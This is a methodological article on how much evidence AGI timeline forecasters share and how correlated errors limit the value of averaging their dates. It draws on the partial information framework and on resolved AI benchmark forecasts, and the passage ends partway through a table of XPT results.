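# Estimating how much evidence AGI forecasters share before any AGI question has resolved

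## Why shared evidence matters when AGI forecasts are combined

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do. An AGI forecast is a probability distribution, or the median of one, for the date when AI reaches some defined level of general ability. Volunteers on forecasting websites, expert panels, surveyed researchers and small research groups publish such forecasts, and their central dates currently range from 2027 to the 2090s.

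Someone who has to plan around AGI, in a ministry or a charitable foundation, will seldom trust a single forecaster, but can average several forecasts. Averaging helps because people make different mistakes. When one guess is too early and another too late, the errors partly cancel. Averaging helps much less when the forecasters all learned what they know from the same place, because they then tend to be wrong in the same direction, and adding more of them improves the average little.

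### The forecasts a reader will meet

Metaculus is a website where anyone can register and forecast public questions, and it combines the forecasts into a community median. About 1,800 people have forecast one of its AGI questions, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which a user named Anthony posted in 2020. The median was June 2033 in October 2025, September 2032 in a copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026, and October 2032 in Metaculus's own list of AGI questions on July 26, 2026.

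The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry staff, policy researchers and economists in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It also surveys superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier geopolitical tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and produced the latest AGI figures. In 2022 the institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which participants made forecasts and argued with one another. The XPT's AGI forecasts are now four years old, so the institute's current AGI date comes from LEAP.

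Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest round. Researchers answered it in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey. One in ten invited researchers replied, and the survey team thinks that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to.

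The AI Futures Project is a small group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. Its newest forecasts, dated November 10, 2026, appear in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

These forecasters do not all forecast the same event. The Metaculus question depends partly on a Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus criteria. LEAP's question depends on what a majority of the panel eventually agrees has happened.

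| Forecaster | Event | Central date | Date of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus community | A single AI system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, among other tests | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most panelists agree that a commercial AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
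| LEAP superforecasters | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| AI Impacts survey (Portfolio) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | December 2024 |
| AI Impacts survey | Every occupation becomes automatable | 2098 | December 2024 |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | A company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI | 2027 | November 2026 |
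| AI Futures Project | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | November 2026 |

The two AI Impacts rows come from the same survey but lie 56 years apart, which shows how much the wording matters, although the survey team does not know why the gap is so wide. Averaging Metaculus's 2032 with LEAP's 2050 would therefore give a date that doesn't correspond to any particular event. Everything below assumes that the forecasters are predicting the same event.

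### How ten forecasts can rest on one dataset

Suppose a foundation officer asks ten people when AGI will arrive. Some months earlier, a testing group published a chart of how fast AI systems were improving at long tasks. The first of the ten extended the line on the chart and wrote a post about it. Three others read the post and moved their own dates towards hers. Two built computer models whose most important input was the slope of the line. One entered a forecast on a public website after looking at the community median, to which several of the others had already contributed. Another read a newspaper article about one of the models, and the last two answered a survey after hearing colleagues discuss it. Nobody copied anyone else outright, and each can give reasons in their own words.

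The officer receives the dates 2030, 2031, 2031, 2032, 2033, 2033, 2034, 2035, 2035 and 2036. They average 2033, and their narrow spread may make that average look more reliable than it is. Suppose the tasks on the chart were easier than real work, so the line climbed too steeply, and AGI arrives in 2040. All ten forecasts were too early, by four to ten years, and their average was seven years too early. Averaging removed the small individual differences between the forecasts but not the error they all took from the chart. If each forecast had been based on separate evidence, some would probably have been too late, and the average would have been closer to 2040.

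Published forecasts show parts of this pattern. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a given success rate. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and the METR graph is the first reason he gives. He also praises the AI Futures Project's modelling, and he co-wrote *AI 2027*. LEAP had its panelists forecast METR's time horizon and the date of AGI in the same wave.

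The AI Futures Project's own forecasts moved sharply after a different METR document. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and had guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues worked out what this implied for the pace of research, and got a value that had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model. Before that, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Afterwards all of them expected one in 2027, and they named the METR report as "the single biggest source" among many. Treating their forecasts as half a dozen separate opinions would therefore count one report several times. It is hard to say how many times, because each of them also has other evidence, and Alexander's graph and the Anthropic estimate are different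 data even though METR produced both.

The same doubt applies to agreement between whole methods. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they take this as a stronger signal because the methods are independent. But they also warn that forecasting communities and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. If they are right about this, the agreement deserves less weight than it would if the methods were independent.

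Forecasters can disagree even when they rely on the same evidence. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AGI. Two people can read the same chart and give dates a decade apart because one expects the trend line to bend. An error in the chart would still make both dates wrong.

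### Error, error correlation and overlap

A forecast error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a forecaster who gave 2033 for an event that happens in 2040 has an error of −7 years. The variance of a forecaster's errors over many questions, written σ², measures how widely they scatter. Its square root, σ, is the standard deviation, which is in years and gives the typical size of a miss.

Error correlation, written r, is how strongly two forecasters' errors go together. At r = 1, their errors are always proportional, so whenever one is too early, the other is too. At r = 0, knowing how far one missed does not help predict how far the other did.

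Information overlap is the evidence that two forecasters share. For two equally informed forecasters, the overlap share, λ, is the fraction of each one's evidence that the other also has, from 0 to 1. If each relies on ten equally informative facts and six of them are the same, λ = 0.6. Overlap raises the error correlation, r, but r and λ are different numbers because nobody has evidence that settles when AGI will arrive, and what nobody knows contributes equally to everyone's error.

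### What correlation does to an average

Take n forecasters whose errors have the same variance σ², and suppose that any two of them have the same error correlation r. The error of their plain average is the sum of their errors divided by n. The variance of the sum has two parts: n variances of σ² each, and a covariance of rσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different forecasters. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which gives

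variance of the average = (nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²) / n² = σ²(r + (1 − r)/n).

The term (1 − r)/n shrinks as forecasters join, because their private mistakes cancel. The term r stays the same, so adding more forecasters of the same kind cannot take the variance below rσ².

With ten forecasters, the variance of the average is σ²(0 + 1/10) = 0.10σ² at r = 0, σ²(0.5 + 0.05) = 0.55σ² at r = 0.5, and σ²(0.9 + 0.01) = 0.91σ² at r = 0.9, which is hardly better than one forecaster alone. If a single forecaster typically misses by σ = 10 years, the average of ten typically misses by 3.2, 7.4 and 9.5 years respectively. A reader who assumed the ten were independent when r was really 0.5 would publish a range of dates less than half as wide as it should be.

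These figures can also be expressed as the number of fully independent forecasters who would do as well, which is 1 divided by (r + (1 − r)/n). Ten forecasters with r = 0.5 do as well as 1.8 independent ones, and with r = 0.9 they do as well as 1.1. Even if one averaged the answers of all 1,580 researchers in the AI Impacts survey, and any two of them had an error correlation of only 0.1, the average would be about as good as that of ten independent people. At r = 0.5 it would be about as good as that of two.

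In real groups, the correlation varies from pair to pair, but the formula still holds if r is the average correlation over all pairs. Suppose the ten forecasters split into two camps of five, with a correlation of 0.9 within each camp and 0.2 between camps. Twenty of the 45 pairs are within a camp and 25 are between camps, so the average correlation is (20 × 0.9 + 25 × 0.2)/45, or about 0.51, and the variance is about 0.56σ². The low correlations between camps do the most to reduce the variance, so a new forecaster helps most by belonging to neither camp.

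The formula covers only scatter. If all the forecasters give dates that are five years too early on every question, their average is also five years too early, whatever r is.

### Why r is unknown for AGI, and what can stand in for it

An analyst ordinarily estimates r from past forecasts. The same people forecast many questions, and once the questions resolve (their outcomes become known), the analyst subtracts each outcome from each forecast to get the errors. For any two forecasters, r is the correlation between their errors across questions. The method needs dozens of questions that the same people answered, because an estimate from only a few is mostly noise.

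There are no forecast errors on AGI questions yet from which to estimate correlations. As Sarma and colleagues point out, AGI is a one-time event that has not occurred. Even if it arrived, each forecaster would have only one error per definition, and nobody can compute a correlation from one pair of numbers. Dates that have already passed help only a little, since a forecaster who said 2020 was too early by an unknown amount. Past predictions are also poor data, because most were informal and had vague targets, and nobody tracked them systematically.

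Nobody can observe this overlap, so the remaining option is to use proxies that can be measured today. Errors on AI questions that have already resolved show whether the same people miss in the same direction on nearer-term questions. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, almost everyone expected too little progress over the last 18 months. Provenance, the chain from a stated reason back to the dataset, model or person it came from, can reveal that two forecasters who give different reasons rely on the same source. Revisions, the changes in a forecaster's dates between two points in time, show whether people move together when a piece of AI news comes out. Researchers can also ask forecasters what they relied on and how much they practised deference, which means adopting another person's forecast, wholly or in part, instead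 of judging the evidence themselves.

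## What to estimate, and what unresolved forecasts can show about it

People with the same evidence ought to give similar AGI dates, but forecasts on a single unresolved question can't show how much evidence the forecasters share. Forecasts on a large set of unresolved questions can show part of this if the forecasters meet some demanding conditions. The theory behind this method also shows which quantity is worth estimating.

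### Why one open question cannot reveal error correlation

Suppose three forecasters give medians of 2028, 2030 and 2032. If AGI arrives in 2030, their errors are −2, 0 and +2 years, and their average forecast is exactly right. If it arrives in 2045, their errors are −17, −15 and −13 years. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so someone who has only the forecasts cannot tell which case applies.

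The forecasts determine the difference between any two forecasters' errors, because the outcome cancels when one error is subtracted from another. The first forecaster's error is therefore two years below the second's no matter when AGI arrives. The part of the error that all three share remains unknown, and a high error correlation comes from that part.

Collecting more questions does not remove this difficulty by itself. Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues (2020), in *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners*, studied how to check algorithms when nobody has the right answers. For two algorithms that each estimate a number for many items, they show that the average squared gap between the estimates equals the first one's mean squared error, plus the second one's, minus twice the average product of their errors. The left side is observable, but only that one combination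 of the three terms on the right is. If neither estimator is biased and both have error variance σ², the identity becomes

average squared gap = 2σ²(1 − r).

If two forecasters' dates typically differ by four years, the average squared gap is 16. Many pairs of σ and r fit that average.

| Typical error of each forecaster (σ) | Error correlation (r) |
|---|---|
| 2.8 years | 0 |
| 5 years | 0.68 |
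| 10 years | 0.92 |
| 20 years | 0.98 |

The first row describes two accurate people with unrelated mistakes, and the last describes two people who share large mistakes. Choosing between the rows requires either outcomes or an assumption about how forecasts relate to outcomes.

### Forecasts as partial information

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) proposed the partial information framework, which assumes that forecasts differ because forecasters hold, or choose to use, different parts of the available information. Older statistical models instead treat forecasts as noisy readings of one true value, like thermometers in the same room. *Partial Information Framework* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) extended the idea from probabilities to numerical forecasts and showed how to estimate the model from data.

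One of their examples shows why the model must include how much evidence the forecasters share. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Somebody draws one at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads. Both correctly put the probability that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. If they watched the same flip, the best combined answer is still 2/3. If they watched different flips, the coin has come up heads twice, and the best combined answer is 4/5. The two reports are identical in both cases, so no rule that uses only the reports can be right in both.

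In the general case, the outcome can be modeled as the sum of many small, independent pieces of information, each of which pushes it up or down. Each forecaster sees some of the pieces and makes the best forecast possible from them. A forecaster's informedness, δ, is the fraction of the pieces that they see. The overlap share, λ, now refers to these pieces.

A forecaster's error then comes entirely from the pieces they did not see. Suppose the pool has ten equal pieces and two forecasters see two each, with none in common. Each misses eight pieces, six of which neither forecaster saw, so their errors correlate at r = 6/8 = 0.75 even though they share no evidence. The correlation is high because most of what decides the outcome is hidden from both.

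The algebra is short and does not need the picture of separate pieces. Let Y be the outcome, scaled so that its variance is 1, and let X₁ and X₂ be two calibrated forecasts, meaning that each equals the expected outcome given its maker's evidence. A calibrated forecaster has already used their evidence fully, so whatever part of the outcome they missed, Y − X, is uncorrelated with the forecast X. It follows that Cov(X, Y) = Var(X), and this variance is the informedness δ. The error X − Y then has variance δ − 2δ + 1 = 1 − δ. Multiplying out the covariance of two errors gives

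Cov(X₁ − Y, X₂ − Y) = 1 − δ₁ − δ₂ + Cov(X₁, X₂).

With equal informedness, the covariance of the two forecasts is λδ. Dividing the error covariance by the error variance gives

r = (1 − 2δ + λδ) / (1 − δ).

| Informedness (δ) | r at λ = 0 | r at λ = 0.4 | r at λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

For poorly informed forecasters, r is high whatever they share. AGI forecasters are probably in this position, though nobody knows their δ.

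### From error correlation to overlap

Rearranged, the formula converts an error correlation into an overlap share:

λ = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − δ)/δ.

An analyst who obtains r = 0.9 still needs a value of δ to work out how much evidence the forecasters share. The overlap share λ is 0.9 at δ = 0.5, 0.6 at δ = 0.2, and only 0.1 at δ = 0.1. The conversion can also magnify errors in r. At δ = 0.2, r can only lie between 0.75 (no overlap) and 1 (complete overlap), so an error of 0.05 in r becomes an error of 0.2 in λ. Error correlations measured on resolved AI questions need the same conversion.

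A forecaster's informedness, δ, also depends on the baseline used to measure it. This baseline is the prior, which stands for what everybody knows. Satopää and colleagues note that an analyst can choose the prior, calculate it from past outcomes or estimate it from the forecasts. The second option isn't available for AGI, which has no past outcomes. Suppose a forecaster typically misses by 18 years. Then δ = 1 − (18/20)² = 0.19 against a baseline that typically misses by 20 years, and δ = 0.64 against one that typically misses by 30 years. If r = 0.9, the overlap share is 0.57 with the first baseline and 0.94 with the second.

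An estimate of r shows how much an ordinary average improves on one forecaster, but it doesn't separate shared ignorance from overlapping evidence, and the two call for different responses. Choosing other forecasters from the same poorly informed population can't fix shared ignorance, but overlap varies from one pair to the next and determines how to combine the forecasts one already has.

Suppose the baseline date for AGI is 2060 and two calibrated forecasters, each with δ = 0.2, both say 2050. If they share all their evidence, the second adds nothing to the first, and the combined date is 2050. If they share none, each has a separate reason to move ten years earlier, and the combined date is 2040. In the normal-distribution version of the model, the combined shift is the sum of the two shifts divided by 1 + λ, so an overlap share of λ = 0.6 gives 20/1.6 = 12.5 years and a date in 2047.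 An ordinary average gives 2050 in every case. Satopää and Ungar (2015) prove more generally, in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, that any weighted average of different calibrated forecasts stays too close to the baseline, because averaging does not add up separate evidence. In their example, several people each give an event a probability of 0.9 for different reasons, and their combined evidence should support a probability above 0.9.

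This argument for moving beyond the average holds only if the forecasters are calibrated. If both people who said 2050 were misled, moving the combined date to 2040 would make the error larger.

### Estimating overlap from many unresolved questions

If a forecaster is calibrated, Cov(X, Y) = Var(X), so an analyst can use the variance of the forecasts to estimate how closely they track outcomes. Ordinarily this would require seeing many outcomes. A calibrated forecaster with little evidence stays near the baseline on every question, and one with a lot of evidence moves far from it. Two forecasters who share evidence tend to move in the same direction on the same questions.

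An invented example shows how to calculate r without knowing any outcomes. Two forecasters answer eight questions. On each question, both depart from the baseline by half a standard deviation of the outcome, and each forecaster goes upwards on four questions and downwards on four. They move in the same direction on six questions and in opposite directions on two. Each one's forecasts have a variance of 0.25, so δ = 0.25. The covariance is (6 × 0.25 − 2 × 0.25)/8 = 0.125, so λ = 0.125/0.25 = 0.5. The formula for r then gives 0.83.

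Covariances calculated from real data on a few dozen questions are noisy and can be incoherent, meaning that there is no possible outcome for which all the forecasters could be calibrated at once. Satopää and colleagues therefore change the raw covariances as little as possible until they are coherent and stable enough to use. To decide how strongly to stabilise them, they treat each forecaster's answers in turn as the unknown outcome, predict them from everyone else's, and keep the setting that predicts best. The result is a table with each forecaster's informedness on the diagonal and the overlap of every pair elsewhere.

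This kind of estimate has been tried on the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of people to forecast international political events for a US intelligence research agency. The project suits the test because the organisers decided who worked with whom. Some participants forecast alone and others in teams, and after the first year the organisers moved the top 2% of forecasters, the superforecasters, into teams of their own. If the estimate works, it should show more overlap within teams than between forecasters who didn't work together, and more information among superforecasters than among the rest, even though group membership isn't one of its inputs.

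Satopää and colleagues studied the 100 most active forecasters of the second year, of whom 36 worked alone, 33 belonged to ordinary teams and 31 were superforecasters in five teams. They used each person's latest forecast made between 30 and 60 days before a question was due to resolve, which gave 60 questions. About 42% of the forecasts were missing, so they estimated each pair's overlap from the questions both people had answered.

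The five most active forecasters were three superforecasters, two of them on the same team, and two people who worked alone. The two teammates had a relatively high estimated overlap, and all three superforecasters were estimated to be better informed than the two people who worked alone. In the whole group, the average δ was 0.80 for superforecasters, 0.50 for members of ordinary teams and 0.47 for people working alone.

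This matches what the organisers knew, but it is a better test of informedness than of overlap, because the comparison of teammates rests on one pair in a group of five and the averages for all 100 forecasters concern δ. The method also cannot distinguish confidence from knowledge. A forecaster who exaggerates by moving twice as far from the baseline as their evidence justifies has four times the variance, and so appears four times as well informed. The superforecasters were selected for their accuracy in the previous year, so exaggeration is unlikely to explain their high scores, but no comparable record exists for AGI forecasts. Exaggeration distorts the overlap share less than it distorts δ, because if both members of a pair exaggerate by the same factor, dividing their covariance by their variance cancels the factor.

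A second test used data from an earlier experiment in which about 400 undergraduates looked at the same photographs of 20 people and guessed their weights. As expected, the estimated information was much more uniform there than in the political tournament. It was still not completely uniform, which Satopää and colleagues attribute to students using different parts of what they saw.

They also checked whether the estimates made combined forecasts more accurate. Compared with averaging log-odds (a standard way to average probabilities), using the estimated overlap reduced the typical error by about 21% for forecasts made 30 to 60 days before resolution and by 17% at 60 to 90 days, but by only about 2% at 90 to 120 days. They suggest the gain was smaller at the longest range because there were fewer data, forecasters were probably less well calibrated, and the group knew little that was useful.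 All three reasons would apply far more strongly to an event that may be decades away.

### What breaks for AGI

The method needs at least two related questions, and in practice dozens. A forecaster's probabilities of AGI by 2030, by 2035 and by 2040 count as one question, because they all come from one belief about when AGI will arrive. A panel such as LEAP, whose members answer many questions about AI, comes closer to what the method needs. An analyst with every panelist's answers could estimate overlap across those questions before any of them resolved. The estimate would describe the evidence panelists use for nearer-term AI questions. Applying it to AGI would assume that they use the same evidence in the same proportions for AGI.

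Calibration is a more serious problem. Nobody can check whether a person's AGI dates equal the expected date given their evidence, and Todd's observation that almost everyone expected too little recent progress is a reason to doubt that they do on related questions. If everybody is too late by the same amount on every question, the covariances do not change, so the method can produce a plausible table even when the whole group is badly wrong. Satopää and colleagues say bias should be removed first, in a separate step, but that can't be done here because no AGI question has resolved. Published AGI dates are also usually medians, whereas the basic framework uses expected values. The two can be far apart when a forecaster thinks AGI might take a century.

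A different problem is that the baseline stands for what everyone knows, so the overlap excludes any evidence that everyone has. If an analyst uses today's consensus as the baseline, it already includes most of the evidence from METR's time-horizon chart, and λ measures only what pairs of forecasters share beyond the chart. An analyst who worries that the chart itself is wrong needs a baseline that predates it, so that the chart counts as shared evidence.

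Finally, X₁ and X₂ must be forecasts of the same Y, but the Metaculus and LEAP dates are for differently defined events. An analyst who ignored this would usually underestimate the shared evidence, because differing definitions make forecasts differ more even when they rest on the same sources.

### What one question can yield with extra assumptions

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar estimated both parameters, information and overlap, from one question at a time by assuming that every forecaster is equally informed and every pair overlaps equally. Under those assumptions, forecasts far from 50% suggest a lot of information, and forecasts close together suggest a lot of overlap. They tested the resulting rule for combining forecasts on 44 superforecasters and 123 political questions. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if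 the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Their rule scored 0.123, against 0.132 for the plain average and 0.128 for the average of log-odds. The rule is therefore useful, but the link between closeness and overlap is built into the model, so its estimates can't be evidence that the link holds for a particular group.

Ernst, Pemantle and colleagues (2016), in *Bayesian aggregation of two forecasts in the partial information framework*, consider two forecasters with no track record who each give one forecast on the same yes-or-no question. They point out that one forecast from each person is not enough to estimate the overlap consistently, and that assessing bias requires a series of forecasts. They therefore assume that neither forecaster is biased, that each holds half of the information that exists (δ = 0.5), and that every overlap share from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand.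 Then they average the combined forecast over all possible overlaps, giving more weight to those that make the two forecasts more probable.

For forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8, this gives a combined probability of 0.833, compared with a plain average of 0.700. Fixing the overlap share at one half gives 0.814. Adding the two people's log-odds, which treats their evidence as completely separate, gives 0.857. Ernst and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters a good deal and must be based on practical knowledge of the problem.

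Their model also shows how little two forecasts reveal about overlap. The model starts with a 50% chance that the two forecasters share more than half of their evidence. Applying their formula to answers of 0.6 and 0.8 raises that chance only to about 52%, and even identical answers of 0.8 raise it only to about 70%. Nearly all of the final uncertainty about overlap therefore comes from the starting assumption, and a different assumption would give a different result. With AGI, the analyst would also have to guess δ, which Ernst and colleagues set at 0.5 because that value makes every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely in advance.

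### Two neighbouring methods

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues, who derived the identity about squared gaps, also looked for ways to test, without labelled data, whether algorithms make independent errors. In their main case, three classifiers sort many items into two categories. Assuming independence, one can calculate each classifier's accuracy and the proportion of items in each category from how often each pattern of votes occurs. The true proportion must be a ratio of whole numbers, so if the calculation returns an irrational number, the assumption of independence was false. With four classifiers, one can also repeat the calculation for every group of three and check whether the answers agree. On one of their benchmarks, with classifiers trained on separate features, the answers agreed to within about 1%.

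The same check on groups of three can miss correlated errors when algorithms estimate numbers, a task closer to forecasting a date. Suppose four estimators have independent errors with variance 1. The average squared gap between any two is 2. Now suppose the error variance is 10 and every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9. The average squared gap is 2 × 10 × 0.1, also 2. In both cases every group of three gives the same answer, so the estimators pass the check with an estimated error variance of 1, when the true one may be 10. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues regard perfectly equal correlations as an unlikely coincidence for algorithms, but roughly equal correlations are quite plausible for people who have all read the same few reports.

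Psychologists have scored people on how close their forecasts are to everyone else's, to try to identify good forecasters before any question resolves. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2023) tested these peer scores in an experiment where everyone forecast the same events at the same times. The scores were valid and reliable measures of forecasting talent. Small groups chosen by peer score, and sometimes single forecasters, were nearly as accurate as much larger crowds.

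The approach works when the crowd is roughly right, because forecasters close to the crowd are then also close to the truth. The method in *Online Learning Using Only Peer Prediction* (Liu and Helmbold, 2019) for choosing among experts without feedback requires the consensus to be correlated with the outcomes. Liu and Helmbold warn that comparing each expert with the majority tends to select people who agree with the majority. They therefore adjust the scores for how often the consensus is wrong, which they assume is less than half the time. They can estimate that error rate over a long series of questions, but a single event such as AGI has no error rate to estimate.

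A peer score therefore cannot distinguish a skilled forecaster from one who has read what everyone else has read. Among the foundation officer's ten forecasters, the two who said 2033, the average, would get the best peer scores. The person who said 2036 would get one of the worst, despite being closest to the true date of 2040. Choosing forecasters by peer score also tends to bring together people with the same sources, which increases the overlap in the officer's group.

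### Reading agreement and disagreement

Two people can agree without sharing a source, because both may have found good evidence about the same fact. In the coin example, a forecaster who sees heads gives a probability of 2/3 that the coin is two-headed, and one who sees tails gives 0, since a two-headed coin cannot land tails. Over many draws from the basket, these forecasts explain a third of the outcome's variance, so δ = 1/3. If two forecasters always watch separate flips of the same coin, and each sees only their own flip, the covariance of their forecasts is still positive because both flips carry information about that coin, and it gives λ = 1/3.

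So an overlap share estimated from covariances includes whatever two forecasters both know about the outcome, even if they learned it separately. In the coin example it equals δ, and the same holds in the normal model for two independent noisy measurements of an outcome. Well-informed people therefore overlap a lot even if they have read none of the same sources, which is why the Good Judgment superforecasters overlapped more with everyone. For AGI, the share alone would not distinguish two research groups that had each measured the same trend from two bloggers who had copied one group's chart. A measurement error would probably mislead only one of the research groups, but it would mislead both bloggers.

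Disagreement doesn't prove that forecasters have separate evidence either. In the framework, two calibrated forecasters who start from the same baseline and use the same information must give the same forecast, so any difference between them counts as a difference in information. Satopää and colleagues mention that one could let each forecaster interpret evidence in their own way, but consider it hardly possible to learn the details of each person's interpretation. Having many questions reduces the problem somewhat, because if one forecaster always gives later dates than another by the same margin, their forecasts still rise and fall together. A single question gives no way to tell a habit of interpretation from a difference in evidence.

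Suppose two forecasters extend the same trend line, which reaches a given level in 2032. One publishes 2032, and the other adds ten years for businesses to adopt the technology and publishes 2042. If a corrected line reaches that level in 2037, their dates should be 2037 and 2047. Both forecasts were five years too early, but the gap between them is ten years before and after the correction.

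## Using errors on AI questions that have resolved

People who forecast AGI also forecast nearer events, such as next year's scores on AI benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). When those questions resolve, an analyst can correlate the forecasters' errors, correct the correlations for noise, and use the formula from the previous section to turn r into an overlap share. Whether the result also holds for AGI dates is a separate and harder judgement.

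### Choosing questions and putting errors on one scale

Two people's errors are comparable only on questions that both answered at about the same time. Much of the public record doesn't meet this condition. The team behind the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight predictions from an essay that forecast AGI by 2027, and rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong and the rest as open or too early to grade. Such records measure one forecaster's accuracy, but estimating r requires a second forecaster who answered the same questions.

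The analyst also has to choose the list of questions before looking at the outcomes. A list of famous surprises contains mostly questions that everyone missed, so it makes the estimate of r too high.

A survey by the website AI Digest comes closer to what the method requires. In it, 421 people forecast at the start of 2025 what the state of AI would be at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the outcomes. Some questions are in percentages and one is in dollars, so the last column below puts the errors on a common scale by dividing each by the actual change. A value of −0.25 means the median forecaster expected three quarters of that change. The revenue row uses logarithms because revenue grows multiplicatively.

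| Question | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | Scaled error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.06 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | +0.27 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | −0.43 |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −0.26 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.02 |
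| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | −0.34 |

This scale works poorly when the quantity being forecast barely changes. AI Digest also asked what share of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. The share rose from 0.38% to about 0.63%, but the median forecast was 2%, so the scaled error is about +5.6, large enough to outweigh all the other questions. It is safer to divide by something the analyst can fix in advance, such as how far the quantity has typically moved in a year. Yes-or-no questions need no scaling, because the error is the forecast probability minus 1 if the event happened, and the probability itself if it didn't.

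The revenue question also shows how a survey can create a shared error. AI Digest gave every respondent the same starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included an OpenAI number from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The outdated number explains at most part of the miss, because many respondents extrapolated growth of two to three times a year and revenue grew nearly fivefold. Even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

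Timing caused a smaller problem. The organisers updated the reference scores several weeks after the survey opened, and Epoch AI thinks this is why some respondents based their forecasts on a top score of 55% on SWE-Bench Verified when the best model had already reached about 72%. An analyst who ignored when people responded would mistake some of the resulting disagreement for a difference in judgement.

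### Keeping the shared miss in the correlation

Pearson's correlation coefficient, the usual one, subtracts each forecaster's mean error first. Suppose two people forecast scores on four benchmarks. The first is too low by 20, 30, 20 and 30 percentage points, and the second by 30, 30, 20 and 20. Both have a mean error of −25. Subtracting it leaves +5, −5, +5, −5 for the first and −5, −5, +5, +5 for the second. The correlation between these remainders is 0, so the two are independent by this measure. Yet their average forecast typically misses by 25.2 points (the root of the mean squared error), against 25.5 for each alone.

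An uncentred correlation keeps the error the two forecasters share because it doesn't subtract each forecaster's average error. To calculate it, the analyst multiplies the two errors on each question, averages the products, and divides by the square root of the product of the two mean squared errors. Here the average product is 625 and each mean squared error is 650, so the correlation is 0.96. It also works in the formula for the error of an average if mean squared error replaces variance. The average of the two forecasts then has a mean squared error of 650 × (0.96 + 0.04/2) = 637, and a root mean squared error of 25.2.

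The same idea gives a correlation r for a whole group of n forecasters without comparing them pair by pair. The mean squared error of the group's average forecast, divided by the average mean squared error of its members, equals r + (1 − r)/n. With 40 forecasters and a ratio of 0.58, r is about 0.57. This helps when organisers publish scores for individuals and for the average but not the answers.

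Pearson's coefficient suits an analyst who knows the forecasters' bias and will remove it before averaging. Nobody knows the bias of AGI date forecasts, so the uncentred version is a better guide to how much averaging them will help. The uncentred version is also preferable when the forecasters are calibrated. Their expected error is zero, so if they all miss low on a handful of questions, the cause is something none of them saw, and subtracting the mean would discard the evidence of it. An analyst can reasonably publish both correlations along with each forecaster's mean error.

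The uncentred version has its own problem with yes-or-no questions. If an event happened, everyone's error is negative, even for someone who gave it a 95% chance. On a list where every event happened, any two forecasters would score close to 1, so the list needs to include events that didn't happen as well.

### What the XPT questions revealed

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the most thoroughly scored source of older AI forecasts. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made their forecasts between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, on bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The probabilities below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and each is the chance the group gave to the actual outcome.

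| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
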